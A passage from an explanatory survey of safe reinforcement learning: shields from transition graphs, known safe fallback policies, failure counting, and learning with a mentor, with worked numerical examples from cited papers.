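The coarse policy is safe for every *p*, so the agent can estimate *p* while following it. This solves the problem of a pessimistic shield that prevents the agent from collecting the data the shield needs. In the experiment on this example, only the version that lowers its own limit reached the best reward without violating the real limit.

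Another of their tests, on a smaller cliff grid of four rows and six columns, shows how much the designer may have to know. The agent incurs a cost for walking close to the edge. Both coordinates affect this cost, so the coarse model can't omit either, and the designer has to provide the complete dynamics. With that model, the agent never exceeded the cost limit, while an optimistic learner without it did so for hundreds of episodes.

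An error in the supplied numbers can invalidate the guarantee. If action *b* had an unnoticed cost of 0.1, the coarse policy's expected cost would be 0.19, almost twice the limit. Simão and colleagues leave for future work the case where the coarse model is only approximately correct.

### When the agent cannot see which state it is in

A shield that needs only the graph can also protect an agent with poor sensors. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, use the graph to track every state the agent could be in, given its past moves and observations. This is like updating a consistent set, but with possible states instead of possible environments. They mention an agent that can switch on a light, which is useful and safe unless there is a gas leak. If the agent's observations fit both a normal room and one full of gas,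 the shield blocks the switch until another observation rules out the leak.

The safe exit may differ from one possible state to another, as at the end of the earlier one-way corridor, so the construction has to mark sets of states. The warehouse's five states form 31 such sets, and 50 states form about a million billion. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020), the source of Carr and colleagues' method, makes the problem manageable by looking for a large safe region instead of the largest one. It also stresses that the region does not depend on the probabilities.

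Carr and colleagues trained agents on six grid problems for 5,000 episodes each. A standard learner without a shield broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 episodes and kept breaking it after training, while the same learner with a shield never broke it. Telling an unshielded agent which states it might be in was not enough to keep it safe, because this information covers the past and not the possible effects of the next action.

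In another experiment, agents lost the shield after 1,000 episodes. Those that lost it suddenly averaged 1,867 violations during training, but those that lost it gradually averaged only 27. A designer who can tolerate a few failures could therefore use a strict shield for early training only.

A shield without probabilities also blocks moves that are extremely unlikely to cause an accident. In one of the six problems, where the agent has to escape from a faster robot, the shield prevented moves that had a very low chance of a collision, and the agent performed only slightly better with it than without it. Guaranteeing zero risk can greatly limit performance when every useful action carries some remote danger.

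### Missing and superfluous edges

For the shield to guarantee that the agent never enters an unsafe state, the model must include every transition that the real system can make, though it may also include transitions that never happen. The shield allows a move only if all its outcomes in the model are unmarked. If the real outcomes are among these, they are unmarked too, so the agent always arrives in a state where the shield allows another such move. Carr and colleagues prove this for agents with partial observations, and *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses the same condition.

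An extra edge can only make this shield stricter. If the warehouse designer wrongly believes that driving forward from the dock can end in the pit, the robot stays safely at the dock but does no useful work. A model in which every move can lead anywhere satisfies the condition automatically, but the backward passes then mark every state, which leaves the agent no better off than if it had no prior assumption.

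Extra edges are harmful if the shield must also guarantee that the agent reaches a certain place, such as home. Suppose a room's only exit is a jammed door that never opens, but the model includes a chance that it opens whenever the robot pushes it. The shield lets the robot enter the room, because in the model repeated pushing eventually opens the door. The robot never reaches an unsafe state, but it never gets out either. Carr and colleagues require the exact graph for guarantees of this kind.

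One missing edge can invalidate the safety proof for the whole system. Suppose the designer overlooks the slide from the ramp to the ledge and lists only the hall as the outcome of going back from the ramp. The passes then mark only the ledge and the pit, so the shield allows the robot onto the ramp. If the robot goes back and slides to the ledge, it has no safe move left. Even if every other entry in the graph is correct, the robot's risk can reach the 89% calculated above or more. Interval estimates don't protect against a missing edge, because methods like that of Brorholt and colleagues give intervals only to transitions in the graph and fix the probability of all others at zero.

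Testing can't prove that an edge is absent, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out, unless the designer makes another prior assumption by setting a minimum probability like the one ASE uses.

A graph can also become incomplete after someone has checked it. For example, oil may spill on a dry ramp, and the robot may have no evidence of the oil until it slides. In *Fear Field*, Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues note that after a significant change in the dynamics, shielding methods can't guarantee safety until someone updates the shield's model.

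A designer who only wants to avoid failure should therefore include in the model any outcome that might be possible. The warehouse robot would then stay off the ramp even if nobody has ever seen a robot slide there.

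## Starting from a known safe policy, and the cost of starting without one

Even an agent that only has to control the temperature of a room needs some knowledge before its first move. Let *x* be the number of degrees the room is above its target and *u* the setting of a unit that can heat or cool. One hour later, the deviation is

*x*′ = *ax* + *bu* + *w*,

where *a* is the share of the deviation that would remain with the unit off, *b* is the strength of the unit and *w* is a random disturbance, such as an open window, that averages zero. The agent knows neither *a* nor *b*.

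Schiffer and Janson (2024) study systems of this kind in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*. They count an input as safe if the expected next state, *ax* + *bu*, stays within fixed limits. Suppose the limits are −2 and 2 and the room is 1 degree too warm, so *x* = 1. No input is safe in every possible system, because for any *u* the agent chooses, there is a possible system with *b* = 1 and *a* = 3 − *u*, where the expected deviation is 3.

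The one exception is *x* = 0, where the input *u* = 0 gives an expected deviation of zero whatever *a* and *b* are. Schiffer and Janson start their system there, although they write that no first action is safe for all values. But the agent learns nothing about *a* or *b* from this input, because the next deviation is only the disturbance. Once the disturbance has moved the room off target, the argument applies.

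Every system in which the unit has some effect has a safe controller, *u* = −*ax*/*b*, which brings the expected deviation back to zero. As at the end of the one-way corridor, each environment has a safe choice, but that choice differs between environments.

### How much knowledge is enough

Schiffer and Janson give the agent a range for *a* and a range for *b*. If the limits are −D and D and the disturbance is never larger than W, the following condition is enough, apart from a term that vanishes in long runs:

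width of the wider range ≤ D / ((1 + *a*_max/*b*_min)(D + W)).

With D = 2, W = 1 and both *a*_max and *b*_min equal to 1, each range may be at most 1/3 wide. Suppose *a* lies between 0.7 and 1 and *b* between 1 and 1.3. The agent can treat any pair in these ranges as the true one. If it picks, say, *a* = *b* = 1, it sets *u* = −*x*. In the worst case, *a* is actually 0.7 and *b* is 1.3, so the expected next deviation is −0.6*x*. Its size is at most 1.8 degrees because the room is never more than 3 degrees off.

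If the range for *b* is wrong and the true value is 2, each correction overshoots. Even without any disturbance, a deviation of 1 degree becomes −1.3, then 1.69, then −2.2, which is outside the limits.

The ranges are useful because they let the agent identify one controller that is safe for every pair inside them. Schiffer and Janson's main assumption is that the agent has such a controller, and they show that narrow enough ranges are one way to get it. They describe this assumption as equivalent, apart from terms that vanish in long runs, to being able to identify any safe controller. Safe learning is clearly impossible if the agent can't identify one.

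The controller must stay safe when small random changes are added to *u*, because the agent needs those changes to learn *a* and *b* separately. With *u* = −*x* alone, the next deviation is (*a* − *b*)*x* + *w*, so the agent can learn only the difference between *a* and *b*. A room with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.3 then looks the same as one with *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 1.

Once the agent has started, the safety limits can help it learn. If disturbances often push the room close to a limit, the agent has to change its usual ratio of *u* to *x* to stay inside, and these changes let it estimate *a* and *b*. Schiffer and Janson prove that the extra cost of not knowing the system then grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps T, compared with T^(2/3) in general. Over a million steps, that is 1,000 compared with 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

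Their proofs cover one state variable and one input. For more complicated dynamics, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the corresponding assumption that at least one policy keeps the expected cost below the limit, with some margin, under all the dynamics its prior allows.

### Exploring while a way back exists

An agent that only follows its safe policy stays safe but may never improve. To explore, it can use that policy as a fallback. Before each departure from the policy, the agent checks that it could still return to safety under every model it considers plausible. If the check fails, it follows the fallback.

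*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) applies this to systems that run without resets, such as a drone in flight. The drone starts in a set of states where a known policy can keep it forever under every plausible model. It may plan a flight out of the set, but the flight has to obey the constraints and end back inside under every plausible model. When it takes new measurements partway through, it replans from its current state. If it finds nothing worth exploring from there, it completes its previous plan and returns. The drone therefore always has a way back, but it doesn't have to return to the set after each measurement.

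The drone chooses flights that, under at least one plausible model, reach a place where its predictions are uncertain. If the real flight follows the model's prediction, the drone reaches that place and collects data. If the flight strays far from the prediction, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the drone has collected data at that point.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never violates its constraints and in finite time learns all it safely can, to within a chosen accuracy. They assume that the noise is bounded, that the dynamics are smooth with a known norm bound, and that the agent can steer between any two states in the safe set. Even under these assumptions, the agent can't find safe policies that are disconnected from those it starts with, much as the robot in the section on Lipschitz bounds could never cross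 the trench.

Checking every plausible model usually takes too much computation. Vignola and colleagues instead draw random models from the prior and require a policy to be safe in all of them, with a margin. This works if at least one of the random models is close to the true dynamics. Suppose a random model of one state variable has a 5% chance of staying within the required tolerance of the prior's average prediction, and the norm bound is 2. Their formula then requires about 680 models for 99% confidence, and more than two billion if there are four such variables. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer were enough in practice, but their proof does not cover smaller numbers.

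### A race car with a cautious prior policy

The method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, called SOOPER, decides at every step whether the learning policy may act. At step *t* it allows an action *a* in state *s* if

cost so far + γ*ᵗ* Q(*s*, *a*) < *d*,

where *d* is the cost limit for the episode, γ is the discount factor, and Q(*s*, *a*) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and following the prior policy from then on. Suppose the limit is 10, the agent has already incurred a cost of 4, and discounting is negligible. If Q is 5, the total is 9 and the agent may take the action. If Q is 7, the prior policy takes over.

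SOOPER computes Q in its average model and adds a penalty wherever that model is uncertain. The theorem can require a very large penalty. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, costs of at most 1, a noise level of 0.1 and a confidence factor of 2, the penalty is about 5,900 times the model's uncertainty. An uncertainty of 0.001 then adds almost 6 to the estimated cost of a single step.

The agent also trains in its own model, where any action that would trigger a switch to the prior policy ends the episode. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from then on, so it learns to avoid the switch whenever it can do better by itself.

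The guarantee depends on four assumptions: the noise is normally distributed; the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, reward and cost are known; a bound on the norm of the dynamics is known; and the agent has a prior policy that meets the cost limit under every model it initially considers plausible. Designers can obtain such a policy from recorded data, or from a simulator if they know how much the simulator can differ from reality.

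The guarantee limits the expected discounted cost of each episode. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start, so a policy that reliably crashes late can still meet a modest limit. The proof also assumes that someone resets the system after each episode. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* lists both learning without resets and satisfying constraints with high probability in particular states as open problems.

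The experiments used five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the prior policy had trained on. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning in all five, and did at least as well as every other method that stayed within it. In another test, the prior policy was learned from two million recorded steps, and SOOPER again improved on that policy without exceeding the limit.

The hardest test used a real remote-controlled car that made 60 decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its prior policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, the car ended with about twice the prior policy's reward and met the constraint throughout. This is good evidence that the method works on hardware, but weaker evidence for the theorem, because the practical version estimates uncertainty from disagreement among several neural networks, without proof that the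 true dynamics lie within the estimated range.

If the prior policy is not safe on the real machine, the fallback fails when the agent relies on it. Suppose the simulator assumes a dry floor but the real floor is wet. The agent drives fast towards a tyre because it calculates that the prior policy can still brake in time, and the car slides into the tyre. The agent had no other reason to think the approach was safe.

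### Zero violations on average

Some guarantees of "zero violation" allow quite reckless behaviour. The agent in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* knows a safe policy and its expected cost. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each costing at most 1, the limit on the expected total cost is 5, and the safe policy has an expected cost of 3. In the first episode, the agent follows the safe policy throughout with probability 5/7, and otherwise chooses every action at random. A random episode can cost at most 10, so the expected cost is at most 5/7 × 3 + 2/7 × 10 = 5, which meets the limit.

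Before it has learned anything, the agent thus acts at random throughout 29% of its episodes. This may be fine if the limit is on fuel, but if each unit of cost is a fall, the designer has to set a much stricter limit. With a limit of 0.01 and a safe policy that has zero cost, the chance of a random episode drops to 1 in 1,000.

The coin works because the worst possible cost is bounded and the agent knows how far the safe policy's cost is below the limit. Liaw and Plaut note that methods with a safe fallback action generally rely on these two assumptions to achieve zero violation. If the agent knows the safe policy but not its cost, it repeats the policy until it has enough data to establish a clear enough margin, which can take many episodes. With a limit of 5, a safe policy cost of 3, a planned run of 10,000 episodes and δ = 5%, it takes about 1,530 episodes. With a cost of 4, it takes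 about 6,100.

### What doing nothing presupposes

Doing nothing is a simple candidate for a fallback. For an agent that may abstain, Liaw and Plaut proved an impossibility result that applies when all inputs are far from anything familiar. They also give an algorithm for an easier case, where inputs come independently from one fixed distribution.

The algorithm defines a trusted region around the familiar inputs, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells. In each cell, the agent commits to its existing policy until it is confident enough from the rewards that committing does harm, then abstains from then on. For 10,000 rounds and one-dimensional inputs, the radius is 9.2 and the cells are 0.046 wide, which makes about 400 cells.

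The agent still makes mistakes inside the region, but they can't be arbitrarily bad. The reward is positive at the most familiar input and falls by at most 1 per unit of distance, because the Lipschitz constant is 1. No commitment in this example therefore has an expected reward below about −9.3. The total loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds, though in ten dimensions the bound on that loss grows almost as fast as the number of rounds.

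Abstaining has to be harmless for every input, and the agent's choice must not affect which input comes next. In the room, doing nothing meets neither condition. If *a* is 1.2, perhaps because machinery in the room produces more heat as it warms up, a deviation of 1 degree grows to 2.07 degrees in four hours with the unit off. A car on a motorway can't safely abstain from steering either. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* likewise criticises an earlier method for relying on an emergency stop that works in any state.

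An agent that can always abstain therefore already has a known safe policy that works everywhere. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their model has no traps, and suggest studying environments with traps in future work.

### Counting failures without a safe policy

An agent with no safe policy can't guarantee that it will avoid failure, but it may be able to limit how often it fails. In *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) consider a row of machines, some of them faulty. Each use of a machine fails with a fixed probability that the agent does not know.

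If only flawless machines are acceptable, the agent can discard each machine at its first failure. A machine that works 90% of the time lasts ten uses on average, and one that works 99.9% of the time lasts 1,000. The agent never discards a flawless machine, and the total number of failures can't exceed the number of faulty machines.

Usually a small failure rate is acceptable. Suppose a machine must work more than 90% of the time, and the agent wants to keep machines that work at least 95% of the time. The agent gives each machine a score that starts at zero. A failure adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693, because failures are twice as likely at a 90% success rate as at 95%. A success subtracts ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.054. The agent discards the machine when the score reaches ln(1/α), where α is the permitted chance of discarding a good machine. With α = 10% the threshold is 2.303, so the agent discards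 a machine that fails on its first four attempts.

Castellano and colleagues prove that the agent discards every unacceptable machine with probability 1, after an expected number of uses of at most

1 + ln(1/α) / D,

where D measures how easily the data distinguish the two success rates. In this example D is 0.0207 and the bound is about 112 uses, or some 11 failures for a machine that works exactly 90% of the time. Worse machines go sooner. One that works 80% of the time lasts about 25 uses at most on average. If the agent wants to keep machines that work 92% of the time, the bound rises to about 910 uses. The agent keeps each good machine with probability at least 1 − α, but has no guarantee of keeping one whose success rate lies between the two standards.

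The agent makes only finitely many bad trials because it doesn't look for the best machine. Finding it would require trying inferior machines forever, at a slowly falling rate. Cohen and colleagues' theorem on asymptotically optimal agents showed that, under its assumptions, an agent that keeps exploring like this is eventually destroyed or incapacitated when a trial can be fatal.

In this model, a failure has no effect on later trials. If a failure ended the run, a guarantee of finitely many failures would be useless. The agent can identify a faulty machine only by seeing it fail, so if at least one machine is faulty and the agent keeps choosing at random from those that remain, it will eventually encounter a failure with probability 1.

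### Shields learned from experience

In most environments a failure depends on a sequence of moves, so the agent has to learn dynamics as well as failure rates. The shields in the previous section needed a graph or a coarse model before training began. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) starts with a shield that allows every action. After each 1,000 episodes, it builds a model from the recorded runs by merging situations that seem to have the same future, then computes a new shield from that model.

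During training, the program treats any action not yet tried in a given situation as leaving the agent where it is. After training, it treats every such action as breaking the safety rule. Tappler and colleagues explain that using this cautious assumption from the start would prevent exploration.

They accept some violations, since an agent learning by trial and error has to try unsafe behaviour to find out that it is unsafe. Their experiments used 24 grids with pits and slippery squares. On a medium-sized grid where the route zigzags between pits, agents with and without learned shields both consistently fell into pits early in training. Those with shields began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and those without took about twice as long. On grids where the pits were further from the best route, the shields made hardly any difference.

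Even this agent has some prior knowledge. Its designers tell it what counts as a failure, what kind of ground it is on and whether there is a pit next to it. The learned model uses only this information, not the agent's coordinates, so the agent can learn about many similar squares from one fall. If two squares look alike but one is more slippery, the model may fail to distinguish them.

Tappler and colleagues mention a related method by Waga and colleagues, which also learns shields during the run but assumes that the environment is deterministic. That assumption can greatly reduce the number of failures. On the cliff grid from the first section, eleven moves lead over the edge. If every move always has the same result, an agent that returns to the start after each fall and never repeats a move that caused a fall will fall at most eleven times. If moves sometimes slip, trying each move once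 is no longer enough to learn which ones can lead to a fall.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* gives a guarantee of this kind for an agent that knows neither a safe policy nor its cost, provided that some policy stays strictly within the limits. The agent finds such a policy during an initial estimation phase and uses it as its fallback afterwards. The total violation is then at most a constant, however many episodes follow. In the ten-step example with a limit of 5, an episode can exceed the limit by at most 5, so an estimation phase of 200 episodes adds at most 1,000 to the total violation.

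### When failures are affordable

All these limits on the number of failures assume that the agent, or another like it, can try again. This is true in a simulator, and may be true of cheap hardware that someone can put back at the start, such as a toy car that bumps into tyres. If nobody is below a cliff, a designer with a hundred inexpensive robots that share their data could even accept losing eleven of them over it.

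A limit on the number of failures doesn't account for their severity. In Castellano and colleagues' model, a machine that jams and a machine that catches fire each count as one failure. Liaw and Plaut give the example of a self-driving car, which can't compensate for a fatal crash by driving more safely afterwards. A guarantee of at most eleven failures is no better than no guarantee for that car, for a gas turbine, or for the only rover on a planet.

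Designers often combine the two approaches. They let the agent fail in a simulator until it learns a cautious policy, then use that policy as the fallback on the real machine, as with the race car. If even one failure is unacceptable and the designer has no trusted simulator, someone who already knows how to operate the machine has to provide the safe policy, either before learning starts or as advice during learning.

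## A learner that can ask a mentor

An agent with a mentor can get past the junction with two exits by asking which way to go. If it asked before every action, it would be exactly as safe as the mentor, but the mentor would have to choose every action. An agent is more useful if it can ask less and less often while staying almost as safe, but whether it can do so depends on what else it knows.

### Payoffs that multiply

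Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study this problem over a run of T rounds. In each round the agent sees an input and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who then shows it what to do. The payoff μ*ₜ* is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round *t*, given that none has happened before. The agent's chance of surviving the whole run is therefore the product

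μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Suppose a delivery drone has to choose between a mountain route and a valley route on each trip. The input is the wind speed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the mentor is an experienced pilot. The drone never observes the payoffs, because a safe landing does not show how likely a crash was. It learns only from the route the pilot chooses when it asks. An agent that abstained, as in Liaw and Plaut's model, would not see the pilot's choice either.

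Regret here is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per round approach zero, and an agent that makes √T mistakes meets that standard. But if each mistake carries a 1% risk of a crash, the agent survives 10,000 rounds with probability 37% and a million rounds with probability 0.004%.

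### Borrowing advice from similar inputs

To ask less often, the agent has to reuse old answers. The paper assumes that it can do so between similar inputs, and calls this local generalization. If *m*(*x*) is the mentor's action at input *x*, then

|μ*ₜ*(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ*ₜ*(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ L × d(*x*, *x*′)

for every two inputs *x* and *x*′. Suppose L is 1 and the pilot chose the mountain route at a wind speed of 0.50. At 0.51, that route is at most one percentage point riskier than whatever the pilot would choose there.

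If the mentor always picks the best action, this condition follows from a Lipschitz bound on the payoffs, with a constant twice as large. With a Lipschitz bound alone, the agent would also need a safe seed. If the mentor's choices are safe, each answer works like a new safe seed at the input where the agent asked.

### Why a mentor and smoothness are not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that these two assumptions do not suffice. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, so the agent can be almost certain to fail even when the mentor is certain to survive. This is true even if the inputs are uniformly random and the agent knows L and every input in advance.

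The proof cuts the input range into *f*(T) sections of equal width, each with its own right action. With 1,000 sections, the mountain route might be right between wind speeds of 0.500 and 0.501, and the valley route between 0.501 and 0.502. The right action's payoff is always 1. The wrong action's payoff is also 1 at the edges of the section, but it falls as steeply as L allows toward the middle, where it reaches 1 − L/(2*f*(T)).

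Both actions are perfectly safe at every edge, so the right action can change there without violating the limit. An answer in one section therefore reveals nothing about the next, just as passing nine independent junctions revealed nothing about the tenth. If the right actions are random, an agent that has not asked in a section guesses wrong half the time. A wrong guess costs L/(4*f*(T)) on average, so an agent that never asks survives with a probability of about

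exp(−LT / (8*f*(T))).

The number of sections has to be much larger than the number of questions, or the agent could ask once in each section. It also has to be much smaller than T, or the mistakes do too little harm. With T sections and L = 1, even an agent that guessed wrong every time would have at least about a 61% chance of surviving a long run. The proof uses the geometric mean of T and the number of questions, which is T^0.75 for an agent that asks √T times.

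With L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, there are 1,000 sections, and an agent that asks in none of them survives with a probability of about 29%. With a million rounds, there are 31,623 sections and the probability is about 2%. Asking √T times barely helps. In the shorter run, that means 100 questions, which cover at most a tenth of the sections and raise the probability to about 32%. In the longer run, the probability stays at about 2%.

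A single wrong choice was fatal at the original junction. Here, each wrong choice in the shorter run carries a risk of at most 0.05%, but the agent makes about 5,000 wrong choices.

### Limiting how complicated the mentor's policy can be

The impossibility proof relies on a mentor whose policy can switch between actions any number of times. A guarantee becomes possible again if the agent knows a simple enough class of policies that contains the mentor's. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. Rules of the form "mountain route below some wind speed, valley route above it" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule chooses the valley at a lower speed and the mountain at a higher one. The policies in that proof have a VC dimension of *f*(T), which grows without limit.

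A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated, for example if no band covering 1% of the range receives more than 10% of the probability in any round. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the main theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension. This is a stricter condition, because the Littlestone dimension is infinite even for the simple cut-off rules.

The same paper gives a separate algorithm for cut-off rules that works under any sequence of inputs and shows why simple policies help. The agent divides the range into buckets of width 1/*g*, asks the mentor on its first visit to each bucket, and then repeats the answer there. After T/*g* rounds in one bucket, it splits the bucket in half and asks again in any half where it has no answer.

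If the pilot has a single cut-off, the drone can make mistakes only in the bucket that contains it. There are at most T/*g* mistakes in that bucket, each costing at most L/*g*. After a split, the next bucket allows as many mistakes at half the cost, and so on. The total extra risk is therefore at most

(T/*g*) × (L/*g*) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2LT/*g*².

With L = 1 and *g* = T^0.75, the drone's chance of survival is at most 2 percentage points below the pilot's over 10,000 rounds, and at most 0.2 points below over a million. The drone asks the pilot in at most half of the rounds in the shorter run and at most 16% in the longer one.

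### Asking when the input is unfamiliar

The main algorithm follows a learned policy and asks when the input is unfamiliar. It works in three steps:

1. The agent gives a weight to each policy in a finite approximation of the class. In a small random share of rounds it asks the mentor, and it lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. In the other rounds it picks a policy at random, according to the weights, and considers the action that this policy recommends.
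3. It finds the nearest input at which the familiarity check led it to ask and the mentor took that same action. If this input is too far away, the agent asks again. Otherwise it takes the action.

For instance, if the learned policy recommends the mountain route at a wind speed of 0.61, the drone checks how far 0.61 is from the nearest wind speed at which the pilot has chosen that route. It ignores times when the pilot chose the valley, even at 0.61.

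The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the familiarity check limits how much risk each mistake adds. For one-dimensional inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about T^(1/3) mistakes over T rounds, and each adds at most L × T^(−2/3) to the risk. The total extra risk is about L × T^(−1/3), and the agent asks the mentor roughly T^(5/6) times. With L = 1 and a million rounds, the agent makes 100 mistakes that each add at most 0.01%, for a total extra risk of 1%, and asks 100,000 questions.

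A longer run can have a lower total risk because the agent knows T in advance and uses a stricter familiarity check when T is larger. With more dimensions, however, few inputs are close to an earlier one:

| Rounds | Dimensions | Extra risk | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 million | 10 | 52% | 72% |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 27% | 52% |

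These figures also leave out constants and logarithms, so they show only how the bounds grow.

The agent can run the algorithm without knowing L, but the risk is proportional to L. If L is 50 instead of 1, the 1% in the first row becomes 50%. Without knowing L, a designer can be sure that the extra risk vanishes as runs get longer, but can't tell how large it is in any particular run.

Similarity is still necessary when the policy class is simple. Suppose the mentor's action always has a payoff of 1 and any other action has a payoff of 0, so a single mistake is fatal. Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can then avoid catastrophe while asking rarely, even if the policy class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are well spread.

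### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, which is too lenient if the agent's actions affect its later inputs. In their 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same state, run them separately, and compare their total rewards. An agent that enters Hell while its mentor enters Heaven then falls short of the mentor by almost the maximum possible reward.

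Local generalization now applies to the dynamics. If the agent borrows the mentor's action from a state at distance *d*, the probability of landing in any set of states differs by at most L*d* from what it would be under the mentor's action for the current state. With L = 1 and *d* = 0.001, borrowing the action raises the chance of landing in a pit by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The proof starts with an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's actions and receives the right answer every time. The first step converts it into one that receives the answer only when it asks the mentor. The second step adds the familiarity check, which keeps the total extra risk of catastrophe low.

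The third step shows that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Since the agent never observes payoffs, it behaves the same way whatever they are, and its guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that represent transition probabilities, which lets them bound how far the agent's states drift from the mentor's. If the total loss in the catastrophe model is at most *r*, the lost reward is at most (T + 1) × *r*.

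For one-dimensional states, the lost reward and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^(3/4) over T steps. Over a million steps, each is about 32,000, so the learner loses about 3% of the maximum reward and asks questions on about 3% of the steps. With ten-dimensional states, both percentages are above 50%.

The reward guarantee is an average, so losing 3% of the reward could mean a small loss in every run or a 3% chance of falling into a trap at the start. Plaut and colleagues published the result in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

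### A finite list of possible worlds

Another line of work replaces similarity with Bayesian beliefs. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, states that an agent cannot avoid traps without prior knowledge and proposes a mentor to supply it. People often know how to do a task safely but can't express that knowledge mathematically.

Kosoy's agent starts with a list of N hypotheses. Each one specifies the dynamics of a finite MDP and the mentor's probability of taking each action in each state. The mentor must be "sane" under every hypothesis, meaning that it never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run value, and always has more than some fixed probability of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

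At regular intervals, the agent draws a hypothesis from its beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether, under every hypothesis it still considers, the mentor might take that action. A sane mentor takes only safe actions, so an action that passes this test is safe under all of those hypotheses. If the action fails, the agent lets the mentor decide.

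At the junction, the mentor goes only left in environment A and only right in environment B. Neither exit passes the test, so the agent lets the mentor choose. If the mentor goes left, the agent rules out B and has identified the environment with one question, without risking a fall.

Unlike the agents of Plaut and colleagues, this agent approaches the best possible policy, not just the mentor's. A mentor who chooses at random among safe actions is good enough, because the agent can work out which of those actions earn the most reward.

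With a discount factor γ, the agent effectively looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Ignoring constants, the bound on its average loss is about 10% when it looks 10,000 steps ahead and 1% at 100 million steps, while the bound on the number of questions rises from about 10 to 100. But the constants matter, because doubling the number of hypotheses roughly triples both bounds.

The guarantee fails if the true environment is not on the list. If the designer leaves out B, going left passes the test under every remaining hypothesis. The agent then goes left without asking, and if the true environment is B, it goes over the cliff. The agent can also make this mistake with a complete list, because it discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. Kosoy's bounds include the risk of discarding the true hypothesis.

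Plaut and colleagues object that a finite list is unrealistic in many real settings and that Bayesian beliefs are hard to compute in complex environments. Their method avoids the list but needs a reliable measure of similarity, which Kosoy's method does not need. A designer with a few competing models of a machine could reasonably prefer Kosoy's method, while one with many recorded situations and no good models could prefer the method of Plaut and colleagues.

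### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues designed the agent Mentee in response to their theorem about asymptotically optimal agents. Mentee has one prior over all computable environments and another over the policies the mentor might follow. Most of the time it maximises its expected reward under these beliefs. It never explores by itself, but sometimes lets the mentor act, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn by watching.

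Both priors have finite entropy, so Mentee has a finite amount to learn, and its probability of handing over control falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, Mentee earns at least as much as the mentor would from the same position, provided its planning horizon does not keep growing.

Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee still holds if Mentee falls into a trap. Cohen and colleagues say that they guarantee safe exploration but not overall safety. Mentee may generalise badly and destroy itself while acting on its own beliefs.

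They tested Mentee on the same 100-square grid where their other agents had explored until falling into traps. The mentor had the traps' locations and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than its mentor or any of the three asymptotically optimal agents. It gave the mentor control on about 6.7% of steps.

The test shows that an agent can outperform a weak mentor while asking fairly rarely, but the conditions were favourable. The mentor never made a mistake about a trap, and Mentee correctly assumed that the mentor chose uniformly from some set of moves in each square.

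### Golden Handcuffs

The Golden Handcuffs agent, which Ebtekar and Cohen presented in April 2026, must also avoid causing a disaster while acting on its own beliefs. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows rewards as low as −L, where L now denotes a large penalty rather than a Lipschitz constant. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent therefore believes that trying something new could gain it little but lose it a great deal.

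The proof that asymptotically optimal agents try everything used an environment where one more attempt leads to heaven. This proof uses the opposite kind. For any event that has not yet happened, the agent considers environments that behave normally until it happens and then give −L forever. If the agent gives this outcome probability *q*, its expected value is at most

1 − (L + 1)*q*.

A mentor takes over whenever the expected value falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L permanently is enough to trigger this.

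The agent gives more weight to such an environment if a short program can recognise the event, which might be "the drone flies below 50 metres". Let K be the length in bits of the shortest such program. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent never causes the event before one of its mentors does.

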